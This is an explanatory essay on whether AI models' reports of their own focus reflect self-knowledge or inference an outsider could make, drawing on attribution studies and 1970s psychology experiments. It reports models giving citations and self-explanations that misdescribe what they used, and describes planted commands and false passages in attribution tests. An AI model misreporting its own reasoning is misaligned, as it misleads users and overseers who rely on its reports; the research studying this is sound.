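# Can third-person inference explain why an AI model's reports of its own focus are accurate?

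## What is a report of focus, and what does its accuracy leave unexplained?

A large language model is a program that continues text. When a user gives it a document and a question, it produces an answer. If the user then asks where the answer came from, the model's reply is a claim about its own workings. Researchers can check such claims by measuring, from outside, which parts of the input changed the model's output. The claims are sometimes right, but there is disagreement about what their accuracy shows about the model.

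*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its experiments with a simple example. The model receives a one-sentence document, "The capital of France is Tokyo", and an instruction to follow a relevant document even where it contradicts what the model knows. When asked for the capital of France, the model answers "Tokyo". It must then give the source of that answer as either "context" (the document) or "knowledge" (what it learned in training), and it replies "context". Since the document has only one sentence, this amounts to naming the sentence it relied on.

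A reply like this is a *focus report*, meaning a model's statement, in words or as a ranking, of which parts of its input it attended to or relied on. In other experiments, researchers ask for more detail. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) had models end each answer with a line that began "RELIED ON" and then gave either a supplied item, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage, or "none".

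In the Tokyo case, the report is correct. But anyone who reads the document and the answer, and knows that the capital of France is Paris, can tell where "Tokyo" came from. The model could have inferred this in the same way, or it could have drawn on some record it kept of its own processing, and the reply would be the same single word in both cases.

### What a transformer keeps of its own attention

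Most current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. Within a layer, attention moves information from one token to another, while the other operations process each token separately.

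It happens in units called heads, several to a layer. For every token a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones (later tokens are off limits), turns the comparisons into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights. For all tokens at once:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

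Here Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the length of a key. For a single token with query q, the weight on token j is

w_j = exp(q·k_j / √d_k) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d_k)

and the head's output is Σ_j w_j v_j. The product q·k_j is large when query and key point in similar directions, dividing by √d_k keeps the scores from growing too big, and the softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. Those numbers are the attention weights. Just before the model answers "Tokyo", some head might put 0.8 of its weight on that word in the document and spread the rest over the other tokens.

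An attention head passes on only the weighted sum, not the weights, and in general the weights can't be recovered from the sum. In Vaswani and colleagues' model, each value vector has 64 numbers, so once a head is averaging over more than 65 tokens, infinitely many different sets of weights would give exactly the same sum. The sum may well preserve the meaning of a heavily weighted word, but it need not preserve the fact that the word's weight was 0.8.

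The model does keep the keys and values it has computed for every token at every layer, so that it doesn't have to recompute them each time it writes a new token. This store is called the *key-value cache*, and the model uses it to attend to earlier tokens when processing later ones. The cache doesn't contain queries or attention weights. When the follow-up question arrives, the model can attend to the document again, but with new queries, which pick out what matters for the new question.

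A report that really drew on the earlier focus would therefore need a trace of it, left in the cached vectors during answering, from which a later token could recover what the focus had been. Such a trace is possible because, as Afendulev and colleagues point out, the same question tokens acquire different keys and values depending on the document that came before them. The cached vectors for "What is the capital of France?" might thus differ according to whether the document had answered the question. There is also evidence that usable information of this sort exists. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, which reliably distinguished answers that came mainly from the supplied context from those that came mainly from memory.

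A probe may be able to read information from a model's internal states that the model's own answers don't reflect. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal states of eight models and asked each whether anything had changed. The models' answers were no better than guessing, while a linear probe on the same internal states detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. Ferrara tested whether models notice tampering rather than whether they report their focus accurately, but focus reports could fail in the same way.

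### Measuring use by removal

To call a focus report accurate, one needs a measure of what the model used that doesn't depend on the model's word for it. The usual choice is removal. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the family of methods: delete, mask or replace a piece of the input and take the change in the output as the importance of that piece. As a formula,

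score of a part = output with the part − output without it

where "output" stands for some number, such as the probability the model gives to its original answer. If "Tokyo" had a probability of 0.90 with the document in place and 0.01 without it, the sentence would score 0.89. *Measured information use* is the general name for how much each part of the input affected the output, as estimated from outside in this way.

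Longer passages make it harder, because sentences can work together and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Twenty sentences allow more than a million selections. *SelfCite* (2025) describes ContextCite, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues that avoids testing them all by sampling. The method removes random sets of sentences, measures how probable the original response still is each time, and fits a linear model that gives every sentence a score.

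Zhou and colleagues use a yes-or-no version. They withhold one piece of information and draw four new answers. If the model originally gave the answer that the piece pointed to, and gives it at most once in the four tries without the piece, the piece counts as influential. If the model still gives that answer three or four times, the piece counts as not influential. They don't score cases where it gives the answer twice. A model can make two kinds of error: omission, when it leaves out a piece that mattered, and false attribution, when it credits one that didn't. The score averages the success rates on influential and non-influential pieces, so a model that always answers "none" gets 0.50. On suggestions from users, eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. The test covers reported influence on an answer, and its results give no reason to assume that reports are accurate.

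Attention weights can disagree with removal, though they might seem a more direct measure of use. Jain and Wallace compared the two in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) and found no consistent correlation, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith studied text classifiers that predate today's language models and concluded that attention predicts importance only "noisily". From here on, "use" means use as measured by removal unless stated otherwise.

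Removal has a blind spot of its own, and a small change to the opening example is enough to show it. Let the document read "The capital of France is Paris". The model answers "Paris" and again reports "context". Now take the sentence away: the model still answers "Paris", from memory. By removal the sentence had no influence, and under the scoring rule of Zhou and colleagues the report would count as a false attribution, even though the model may in fact have copied the word from the document. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes the same effect in current attribution methods, which give a passage a lower score when the model already holds the information. The damage can be large. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), the task was to tell whether a claim originated from a given passage, and removing one passage at a time achieved an AUROC of 0.541 to 0.667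 across six models. (AUROC is a measure of how well a score separates two groups; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

So a match between the report and the effect of removal shows that the report tracks what the answer depended on, which differs slightly from what the model attended to. Zhou and colleagues state explicitly that they measure dependence, not internal reliance.

A report can also look right to any reader and still fail to match use. *ProvenAI* (2026) contains a case in which a model had to say whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood shared a nationality. It answered correctly and cited the documents a human would cite. When the researchers removed the ten retrieved documents one at a time, one of the cited documents hardly mattered, while each of seven uncited ones shifted the answer or the set of citations. (Counting a changed citation as influence is generous, so seven may overstate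 it.)

### From an accurate report to a self-model

Tracking focus takes more than describing it correctly. Attention schema theory, which the neuroscientist Michael Graziano developed to explain human awareness, gives a specific account of what else is needed. According to the theory, the brain builds a simplified, constantly updated model of its own attention, much as it keeps a rough model of the body in order to move it. The brain uses this model, or schema, to control attention, and draws on it when a person reports being aware of something. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* that the schema "is not attention itself" and that it also plays a part in understanding other minds. Here, a *self-model of attention* means an internal representation of what the system is currently attending to.

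The standard transformer has attention but no component designed to represent it. Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, added one. Their module takes the raw query-key scores, compresses them into the nearest entries of a learned codebook, reconstructs the scores from those entries, and adds the reconstruction back in before the head computes its final weights. The compressed code describes the pattern of attention and also helps to steer it. (It produces no verbal reports.) Whether ordinary training leads a language model to develop anything comparable is an open empirical question, and accurate focus reports look like evidence that it does. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

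1. The model's focus reports match measured use, more often than chance would allow.
2. So when the model wrote the reports, it had information that bore on what it had used.
3. That information came from the model's own processing, through a source that an outsider with the same text would lack.
4. The internal state that supplied it represents the model's attention, and doesn't merely happen to vary along with it.
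5. So the model represents its own attention, and its reports draw on that representation.

*Third-person inference* means reaching a claim about oneself from evidence and knowledge that an outsider could also have. A model might reread the text, judge what a typical reader would notice, or fall back on what usually matters in tasks of this kind. In each case, steps 1 and 2 hold but step 3 fails. The conclusion could still be true, since a model could have a self-model of attention and not need it for the question at hand, but accuracy no longer supports that conclusion.

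How much support remains for a self-model depends on how well a model without one would have done. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model with a self-model has a 90% chance of passing some accuracy test and a model that only reasons from the text has an 85% chance. Someone who began at even odds on whether a model has a self-model should be about 51% confident that it does after it passes. If the text-only model had a 10% chance of passing, they should be 90% confident.

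Step 3 is a claim of *privileged access*, which means access to facts about oneself through a source that outsiders with the same public information lack. The idea comes from the philosophy of mind, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) explains it with hunger. You know that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from your face or from what you tell them. The paper proposes a strict definition for language models. The first condition is that an observer who has only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover the fact, and the second is that the model can, because its internal states encode it. The Tokyo example fails the first condition, since any reader can recover the source. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the model's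 route to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model could therefore meet this definition even if an outsider could match its reliability by using far more computation.

Privileged access still leaves step 4 unresolved. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient for introspection. The paper points out that everything a language model does is a computation over internal states, yet nobody thinks a model is introspecting on its sentiment representations when it classifies the sentiment of a review. It gives the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an internal vector passes some threshold. The rule could be highly accurate, and it would depend on something no reader of the text can see, but it would not represent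 the state as a state of the system. A focus report might work the same way if some cached value rises when the document supplied the answer and makes the model more likely to reply "context". Whether that mechanism would count as a self-model is a separate question that does not involve third-person inference.

The argument depends on distinguishing whether a report is accurate from why it is accurate. Song and colleagues illustrate this with an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and, when the person wakes, shows them the thermometer and asks whether they have a fever. The person answers correctly about their own body, but they got the answer from an instrument that anyone in the room could have read. The example is aimed at *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), in which Comșa and Shanahan accept a less demanding notion of introspection.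 They count it as a minimal case of introspection when a model correctly infers its own temperature setting, the number that controls how random its choice of words is, from text it has just written. The dispute is partly about what "introspection" means. But under the less demanding notion, accurate self-description does not imply step 3, so anyone who adopts it has to argue for that step separately.

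Zhou and colleagues evaluated a rule that attributes an answer to the user's suggestion whenever the two agree. The rule uses only the text of the suggestion and the answer, with no access to the model's internals, yet it scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on their measure. Models seldom adopt a wrong suggestion unless it swayed them, so agreement with a wrong suggestion is strong evidence of influence. When the suggestion was correct, the rule fell to near chance for the Qwen models in the study, because a model may agree with a correct suggestion without being influenced by it.

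Inaccurate reports don't settle the question either. Song and colleagues' definition allows for a process that makes mistakes, and an attention schema is a simplification by design, so we should expect a system with one to get some details of its focus wrong. The informative cases are those in which an outsider reading the text would infer a different focus from the one the model had. If two sentences in a passage both state the answer and the model took it from the second, an outsider can only guess which sentence the model used, while a model with a usable trace would not have to guess.

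## How could a model describe its focus correctly without tracking it?

A model that keeps no usable trace of what it attended to while answering could still describe its focus correctly in three ways. It can compare the text with its own answer and work out where the answer could have come from (the *rereading route*). It can report what people tend to notice in a text, which it has learned from human writing (the *typical-reader route*). Or it can report what usually matters in tasks of this kind, or for models of this kind (the *learned-prior route*). All three are third-person inference, so an *outside observer* (a person, another model or a classifier with the same public information) could use them too.

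### One deadline or two

An invented example shows how easily the routes agree. A model receives this e-mail:

1. Thanks for joining the call on Monday.
2. The draft reads well overall.
3. Please send me the final report by 14 March.
4. The budget table still needs a heading.
5. Let me know if anything is unclear.

The user asks when the report is due, and the model answers "14 March". Suppose this answer has a probability of 0.95 with the whole e-mail and 0.02 without sentence 3, and deleting any other sentence doesn't change the probability. Removal then gives sentence 3 a score of 0.93 and every other sentence a score of zero. When the user asks what the model focused on, it correctly names sentence 3.

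The model could identify sentence 3 by rereading the e-mail, because no other sentence contains the date in the answer. A typical reader would underline the same sentence. Even someone who had never seen the e-mail could say that the answer to a question about a deadline usually comes from a request with a date in it. The correct report therefore doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

If sentence 5 is changed to "The board meets on the 15th, so the report is due on 14 March," two sentences give the date. Suppose the model depends only on sentence 5, so deleting it cuts the probability of "14 March" from 0.95 to 0.20, while deleting sentence 3 changes nothing. (That would be odd in such a short text but is easier to imagine in a long one.) An observer who sees only the e-mail and the answer has two equally good candidates and will pick the right one half the time.

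The figure of one half assumes that public information gives no clue to which of the two sentences the model depended on. If the model nearly always depended on the later of two copies, anyone who had noticed the pattern could answer "the last one" and score well. The model could do the same if its training data described how such models behave. A fair test therefore needs many e-mails in which position and wording don't predict which copy the model depends on.

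Duplicates also make it harder to measure which sentences the model used. Suppose the model took the date from sentence 5 but would have taken it from sentence 3 if sentence 5 had been missing. Deleting either sentence alone doesn't change the answer, so a deletion test scores both at zero. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes this failure with a question about the release date of a television series, where a genuine announcement and a planted command give the same date. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) also reports that methods which score each piece of context by its marginal effect fail when the context is redundant.

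Shapley values, a common remedy, average a part's effect over every combination of the other parts. If two sentences are interchangeable, whichever is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a score of one half. This divides the credit reasonably but doesn't show which sentence the model used on this occasion. The e-mail test therefore works only where removal singles out one copy, as in the invented figures, or where researchers can intervene inside the model.

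### Rereading the text and the answer

One way a model could do this is by rereading. When the follow-up question arrives, the model goes back to the text, compares each part with the answer it gave, and names the part that states or implies that answer. This requires the text, the answer and some skill at reading, but nothing from the original computation.

The report will be right whenever exactly one part of the text supports the answer and the model took the answer from there. When several parts support the answer equally well, the report can be right only by luck. It also fails when the model would have given the same answer without the text, as in the Paris example of the previous section, because the answer matches the text without depending on it. Text can also influence an answer without matching it. If an angry tone in the e-mail made the model recommend an earlier date, no sentence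 would state that date, and the model would find little evidence of the influence by rereading.

Some attribution methods openly rely on rereading. Wang and colleagues compared several methods for finding which texts in a long context had led to a given output. In one of them, *self-citation*, they numbered the texts and prompted a language model to cite the ones that support the output. Since the prompt includes both the texts and the output, any competent model can respond to it, whether or not it wrote the output. The researchers tried this with both Llama 3.1-8B, which had produced the outputs, and GPT-4o, apparently on the same outputs.

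They planted the sources, so they knew in advance which texts each method should name. In one set of tests, they inserted five copies of a command to give a particular wrong answer into a document of 10,000 to 18,000 words on average, cut into 100-word passages. In the other, the system retrieved 50 texts per question from a database to which they had added five texts that led to a wrong answer. Each method had to name five texts. The table gives precision, the share of the named texts that were planted, as a range over three datasets.

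| Method | Planted commands | Planted false information |
|---|---|---|
| Self-citation by Llama 3.1-8B | 0.21–0.25 | 0.61–0.74 |
| The same task given to GPT-4o | 0.63–0.83 | 0.77–0.88 |
| Removing one text at a time | 0.17–0.21 | 0.24–0.34 |
| ContextCite (random removals) | 0.72–0.90 | 0.74–0.83 |
| TracLLM (removal with a guided search) | 0.94–0.98 | 0.78–0.89 |

GPT-4o was better than Llama at citing sources for Llama's outputs on all six datasets. If Llama had any private record of what it had used, that record didn't make up for GPT-4o's better reading. On false information, GPT-4o was about as accurate as the best removal-based method, so rereading can be very accurate. Removing one text at a time did worst, as expected, since each of the five planted texts could produce the answer.

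Both models were less accurate on the planted commands, probably partly because a command can cause an answer without being evidence for it, and the models were asked for support. The documents in that test were also longer, which may explain some of the difference. Wang and colleagues then took the texts with false information and added to each one an instruction not to cite the passage. GPT-4o's precision fell to between 0.37 and 0.55. The instruction gave the reader a reason not to cite the passage, but presumably didn't make the passage less responsible for the wrong answer.

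### Citations that fit the answer afterwards

Many systems now produce something close to a focus report by default. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents, passes them to the model with the question, and has the model cite them in its answer. Readers naturally assume that the answer came from the cited document. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish a *correct* citation, whose document supports the statement, from a *faithful* one, whose document also had a causal effect on the statement. In what they call *post-rationalization*, a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that fits, which can produce a citation that looks exactly like a faithful one.

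Later work builds on their experiment. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere had trained to give answers with citations. They prompted it to write an answer without citations, then one with them. The researchers then took a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted it at the end of a different document, and ran the model again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was a random one, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

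Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B with a control. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. They then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon instead, although the Ledger article was still there. The citation switched like this for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web text. The two studies differ in model, prompt, planted phrase and scoring, so the drop from 57% doesn't show that models have improved.

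The control was to run the same context without the planted words. For passages that the model had retrieved and ignored, the control rate is zero by design, because removing the words restores the original prompt. The control matters for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. If any citation of such a passage counts, the model cited 79% to 90% of them after the planting, but it had cited all of them before. If only citations attached to the copied claim count, the planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

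Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the final answer. None did detectably better than the original model, and one did slightly worse. A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether the model cites the passage it used.

If a model chose its citations by matching its answer against the documents, we would expect them to follow a few copied words. But both studies ran the model again on an altered text, so the planted words may have contributed to the new answer, and the new citation could be accurate. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the insertion doesn't change where the model looks. Khan and Bhuyan add that the altered passage does contain the copied words, so a model that cites it might just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.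 The experiments are good evidence that matching words can attract a citation, but weaker evidence that the citation misdescribed what the model used.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked at the process from the inside. They gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, each once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied internal activations from one run into the other and watched whether the model became more inclined to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence. One document read "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the question was "What is the capital of Uganda?" An important signal sat on the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was identical in both runs, yet swapping the activation at that one word was enough to restore or break the citation. It seems to mark that the document mentions the same country.

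The activations at the answer word were not among the most decisive, and van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite can run in parallel with producing the answer. Also, when they amplified the relevant components by a factor of 1.2, more than 90% of missing citations appeared and the answers hardly changed.

The previous section argued that a genuine focus report would need some kind of internal trace, and the mark on "Uganda" is an internal trace that depends on the document. But it records that the document and the question share a subject, which any reader can see. The mark also suggests that "rereading" is a slightly misleading name, because a model could do part of the comparison on its first pass through the text and store the result, leaving little to do when someone asks for a source. The study covers one model and mostly single documents, and it deals more with whether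 the model cites at all than with which passage it cites.

Zhou and colleagues reduced the problem by fine-tuning models on labels that credited a piece of information only if removing it would have changed the answer. The trained Qwen3-8B still erred in about one in six responses, mostly by crediting information that agreed with its answer but whose removal would not have changed it.

### Reporting what a reader would notice

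The typical-reader route doesn't require the answer. The model judges from the text and the question which parts a person would find important, and reports those. It can do this because its training data contains a lot of human commentary on texts, such as reviews, exam answers, summaries, and perhaps datasets in which people marked the words that justify a label.

Third-person inference works when the model uses a text much as a person would. In a film review, the word "dreadful" probably matters to both. The inference fails when the model relied on something readers pass over, such as the position of a sentence or the name of a publisher, or when a striking passage had no effect on the output. In those cases the report would still be what a sensible reader expects, so a user would have no reason to doubt it.

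*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compares the words that models pick out with the words that people do. A later version of the paper covers newer models (Gemma3, Llama3.1, Qwen3 and a Mistral model) with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The models judged the sentiment of film reviews, looked for signs of forced labour in news articles, and checked claims about the climate against statements from Wikipedia. For each text, they gave a label and extracted the words that justified it. Human annotators had marked words in the same texts.

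The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the overlap expected by chance and 1 for identical choices. On English film reviews, kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. On forced labour, it was 0.12 to 0.17 for abuse of vulnerability, where the signs are diffuse, and 0.21 to 0.48 for excessive overtime, where words like "hours" are clear signs. On climate claims it was only 0.12 to 0.24, but the three human annotators averaged just 0.36 with one another. When readers differ this much, a model that imitates a typical reader can't agree closely with all of them.

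Agreement with people doesn't show whether the model used those words, so Brandl and Eberle also masked words in the reviews and the forced-labour articles and measured how this changed the model's preference for the correct label. Masking the words the model had named weakened this preference at least as much as masking the words people had named, especially when no more than a tenth of the text was masked. At first sight, this counts against the typical-reader route, since the model's list captured something the human list missed.

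But the steepest drops are partly explained by the order of masking. The researchers ranked the words in each list by how strongly masking them affected the model, and the effect was weaker when they masked the model's words in random order. A model may also annotate more consistently than a group of people without having any special knowledge of itself. Researchers could test this by masking the words one model listed and measuring the effect on a different model. If Llama's list affected Mistral as much as Mistral's own list did, skill at reading the text would be enough to explain both effects.

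The choice of cases also makes a typical reader's guess more likely to be right. For the reviews and the articles, Brandl and Eberle asked for words only when the model had classified the text correctly. A model that relies on an irrelevant cue will often get the label wrong, so this excludes many of the cases in which the words it used would differ most from those a reader would expect. The film reviews were probably in the models' training data, and Brandl and Eberle can't rule out that the human annotations were too.

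Comparing the models' reports with attribution scores, which estimate each word's importance from the model's internal calculations, gives some support to the typical-reader route. On the forced-labour articles, common function words such as "the" and "of" made up 35% to 38% of the most influential words in the models' lists and 34% to 39% in the human lists. They made up only 12% to 25% in the lists from attribution methods, which favoured names, dates, source labels and the marker that opens the input. So the models' reports resemble human annotations more than they resemble attribution scores. This doesn't prove that the reports are wrong, because the opening marker may be important for internal bookkeeping without being evidence for any label.

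*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a model's explanation can become more human-like while becoming less accurate. In the study, a model explains its decision by editing the input in a way that should change the decision, and the explanation is faithful if the decision does change. Larger models produced edits that were more faithful and also better matched the evidence that people had marked. But when the prompt guided the models with rationales, their edits moved closer to human choices and became less faithful.

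People have a similar problem. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) describes experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated. Those reasons can't have come from the process that produced the outcome.

### Relying on what usually matters

The learned-prior route needs the least information. The model identifies what kind of task it has done, then applies what it has learned about what tends to matter in such tasks. It might report that it relied on the sentence with the date after answering a question about an e-mail, or on the plot summary after identifying a film's genre.

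A report can be right most of the time without tracking the model's focus. Suppose a model labels 100 films by genre, and the summary determines its choice for 80 of them. If it always reports that it relied on the summary, it will be right about those 80 and wrong about the other 20. It would also give the same report even if it started using the input differently. Reports made this way must therefore fail on exceptions, and an average over typical cases will hide those failures.

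*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) reports data that fit this pattern. The researchers tested ten models that take both text and images. After a model had answered using two inputs, they asked what it would have answered with each one alone, then supplied each input alone to check. In one task, the models named a film's genres from a plot summary and a poster. Their statements implied that the text alone would have been enough in 48.8% of cases, but it was actually enough in 25.5%. The statements also implied that both inputs were necessary in 14.3% of cases, but both were actually necessary in 38%.

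Another pair of tasks presented the same mathematical problem as text and as an image. The models' statements implied that either version would be enough in 92.6% of cases for one type of problem and 88.3% for the other. In practice, either version was enough in 80.9% and 54.6% of cases. Anyone who knows that the two versions contain the same information would expect them to be interchangeable, as they would be for an ideal solver. The reports matched that expectation more closely than they matched the models' performance, because the models often read one version less well than the other.

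The learned-prior explanation is an interpretation, and Javadov and colleagues don't propose it. Their figures compare overall rates, so they don't show that a model gave the same report in every case. The models also didn't always overstate, since in a driving task with six camera views split into two halves, they underestimated how often either half was enough (41.3% stated, 59.3% actual). The stated and actual answers came from different prompts, though the researchers report the smaller of the gaps they found.

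In the same study, models given only one input predicted what they would answer if the missing input were restored. For film genres, restoring it changed the answer in a median of 70.1% of cases, but the median predicted rate of change was below 10% on every task. Models seem to repeat their current answer by default, and the prompt encouraged this with a note that repetition was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that note for two of the models raised their predicted rate for film genres from 10.3% to 32.0%. Predictions that change this much with the wording of the prompt probably don't rest on a firm estimate of the model's own behaviour.

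A model with a general habit of crediting sources would also credit them whether or not they influenced its answer. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5 mini credited a user's suggestion 71% of the time when the suggestion had influenced the answer and 65% of the time when it hadn't. Someone who read only the first figure might think the model was fairly good at noticing influence. Rereading could also contribute to this pattern, because the model might credit a suggestion when it sees that the suggestion agrees with the answer.

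There is little evidence about how models arrive at their reports. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examined models' explanations of their decisions about whether two database records describe the same thing. In a small qualitative experiment, none of three models had used a principled procedure to work out which fields mattered. The models probably took some kind of shortcut, but the experiment doesn't show which one.

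### Separating the routes

A single report can combine these routes. In the e-mail with two deadlines, rereading narrows the choice to sentences 3 and 5, and a learned habit of favouring the last mention could then select sentence 5. A control aimed at one route may therefore leave a combination of the others. The table lists the predictions for each route on its own and the type of control that targets it.

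| Route | Information it needs | What it predicts about focus reports | Type of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading | The text and the model's answer | Reports follow whichever parts match the answer, and fall to chance between equally good matches | Give an outside observer the same text and answer; change the model's internal state while every word stays the same |
| Typical reader | The text and the question | Reports agree with what people would mark, even where the model used something else | Compare reports with the choices of people or other models; use cases where the model depends on a cue that readers overlook |
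| Learned prior | The kind of task, or general knowledge about models | Reports stay much the same across similar cases and miss the exceptions | Have an observer guess from the task description alone; vary which part matters within one task, and score typical cases and exceptions separately |

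## What does it show if an outsider can guess the same answer?

If a model's reports of its own focus come from third-person inference, an outsider who makes the same inference should be about as accurate. Psychologists tried this comparison on people in the 1970s, and the problems they had also arise with AI models.

### Subjects and observers in 1977

Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people usually explain their own judgements by considering what would plausibly cause such a judgement, rather than by remembering how it came about. In doing so, they rely on theories they share with everyone around them.

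In one experiment, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which the researchers had chosen to steer later answers. Someone who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, should be more likely to say "Tide" when naming a detergent. The cues worked, and on average they doubled the share of students who gave the intended answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said things like "My mother uses Tide". (For about half of those who gave the intended answer this could well have been the real reason, since 10% would have given it without any cue.)

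When the researchers asked directly about the cues, about a third of the students said the cues had probably affected them. But for some words no student reported an influence, and for others far more students reported one than were probably influenced. Nisbett and Wilson then described the study to outsiders and asked how likely each cue was to work. The outsiders' guesses correlated positively with the students' reports, but both correlated slightly negatively with the cues' actual effects.

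In another experiment, students gave something close to a focus report about a text, and researchers measured the influence of passages by removing them. The 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. Neither omission had a detectable effect on how moving the students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the crib passage said it had increased the impact. Students whose version lacked a passage read it afterwards and predicted how it would have changed the impact. Their predictions were very close to the mistaken reports of the students who had read it in the extract.

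The same paper reports the most detailed comparison, an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows. Women read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during her interview. The women judged the applicant in four respects and then said how each detail had influenced each judgement. Observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for that person. The table gives the correlations.

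| Judgement | Readers' reports and actual effects | Observers' guesses and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | Similar to the readers' | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | Similar to the readers' | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | Similar to the readers' | 0.77 |

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report shows awareness of an influence only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers who have just a general description of the situation.

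### Why agreeing in error is different

The readers and the observers agreed on all four judgements, but their agreement on intelligence is weaker evidence about how the readers arrived at their reports. Two sets of numbers that both closely match the facts must also match each other. If one correlates 0.94 with the facts and the other 0.98, the correlation between them has to be at least 0.85, whatever produced them, so the observed 0.99 is not very surprising. A reader who could detect what had shaped her judgement would also have agreed with the observers.

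For liking, the two groups' correlations with the truth hardly constrain their correlation with each other. If both groups correlate −0.31 with the truth, the correlation between them could be anything from about −0.81 to 1. It was 0.89, so something other than the truth made the two groups alike. The obvious candidate is a shared theory about what makes people likeable. A shared error is therefore positive evidence of third-person inference, whereas shared accuracy only means that the report doesn't need any other explanation. Nisbett and Wilson believed that the readers had also used shared theories for intelligence. That is plausible, given the other three judgements, but the figures for intelligence can't establish it.

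The design also made individual self-knowledge hard to detect. Each reader saw one version of the file, so the researchers could measure only the average effect of a detail across groups. Suppose the spilled coffee made some readers like the applicant more and others like the applicant less, and every reader described her own reaction correctly. An observer who guessed the average effect would still have matched the average report. Each correlation also seems to be based on only five data points, one per detail.

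The failures don't give a general error rate either, because Nisbett and Bellows deliberately included influences that most people would find implausible. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that people might do better with coaching, or if someone interrupted them in the middle of a judgement.

They also made an exception that covers focus. They held that a person knows "the focus of his attention at any given point in time", along with current sensations and many private facts, and that this can make the person more accurate than an observer. They doubted that people know the process by which a stimulus leads to a response. On this view, they would trust a report of what one attended to but doubt a report of what one relied on. Language models' reports of focus cover both, and nobody can assume that a model knows its own attention just because people seem to know theirs.

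### People who did better than their observers

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, object that this early work, from the 1970s and 1980s, assumed that everyone weighs all the features of an option and adds them together. Many people take shortcuts, such as deciding on a single feature, and a researcher who fits the wrong model to their choices will underrate their self-knowledge. In the 2025 experiments, only 40% of participants decided the way the older studies assumed.

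Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, described by nine features such as size and nearby traffic. Then they reported how much weight they gave each feature. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting several models of decision-making to each person's choices. The correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 in a study of films. Around half of the participants in the home studies used only one feature, which made a perfect correlation easy to achieve. When participants who used only one feature were excluded, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

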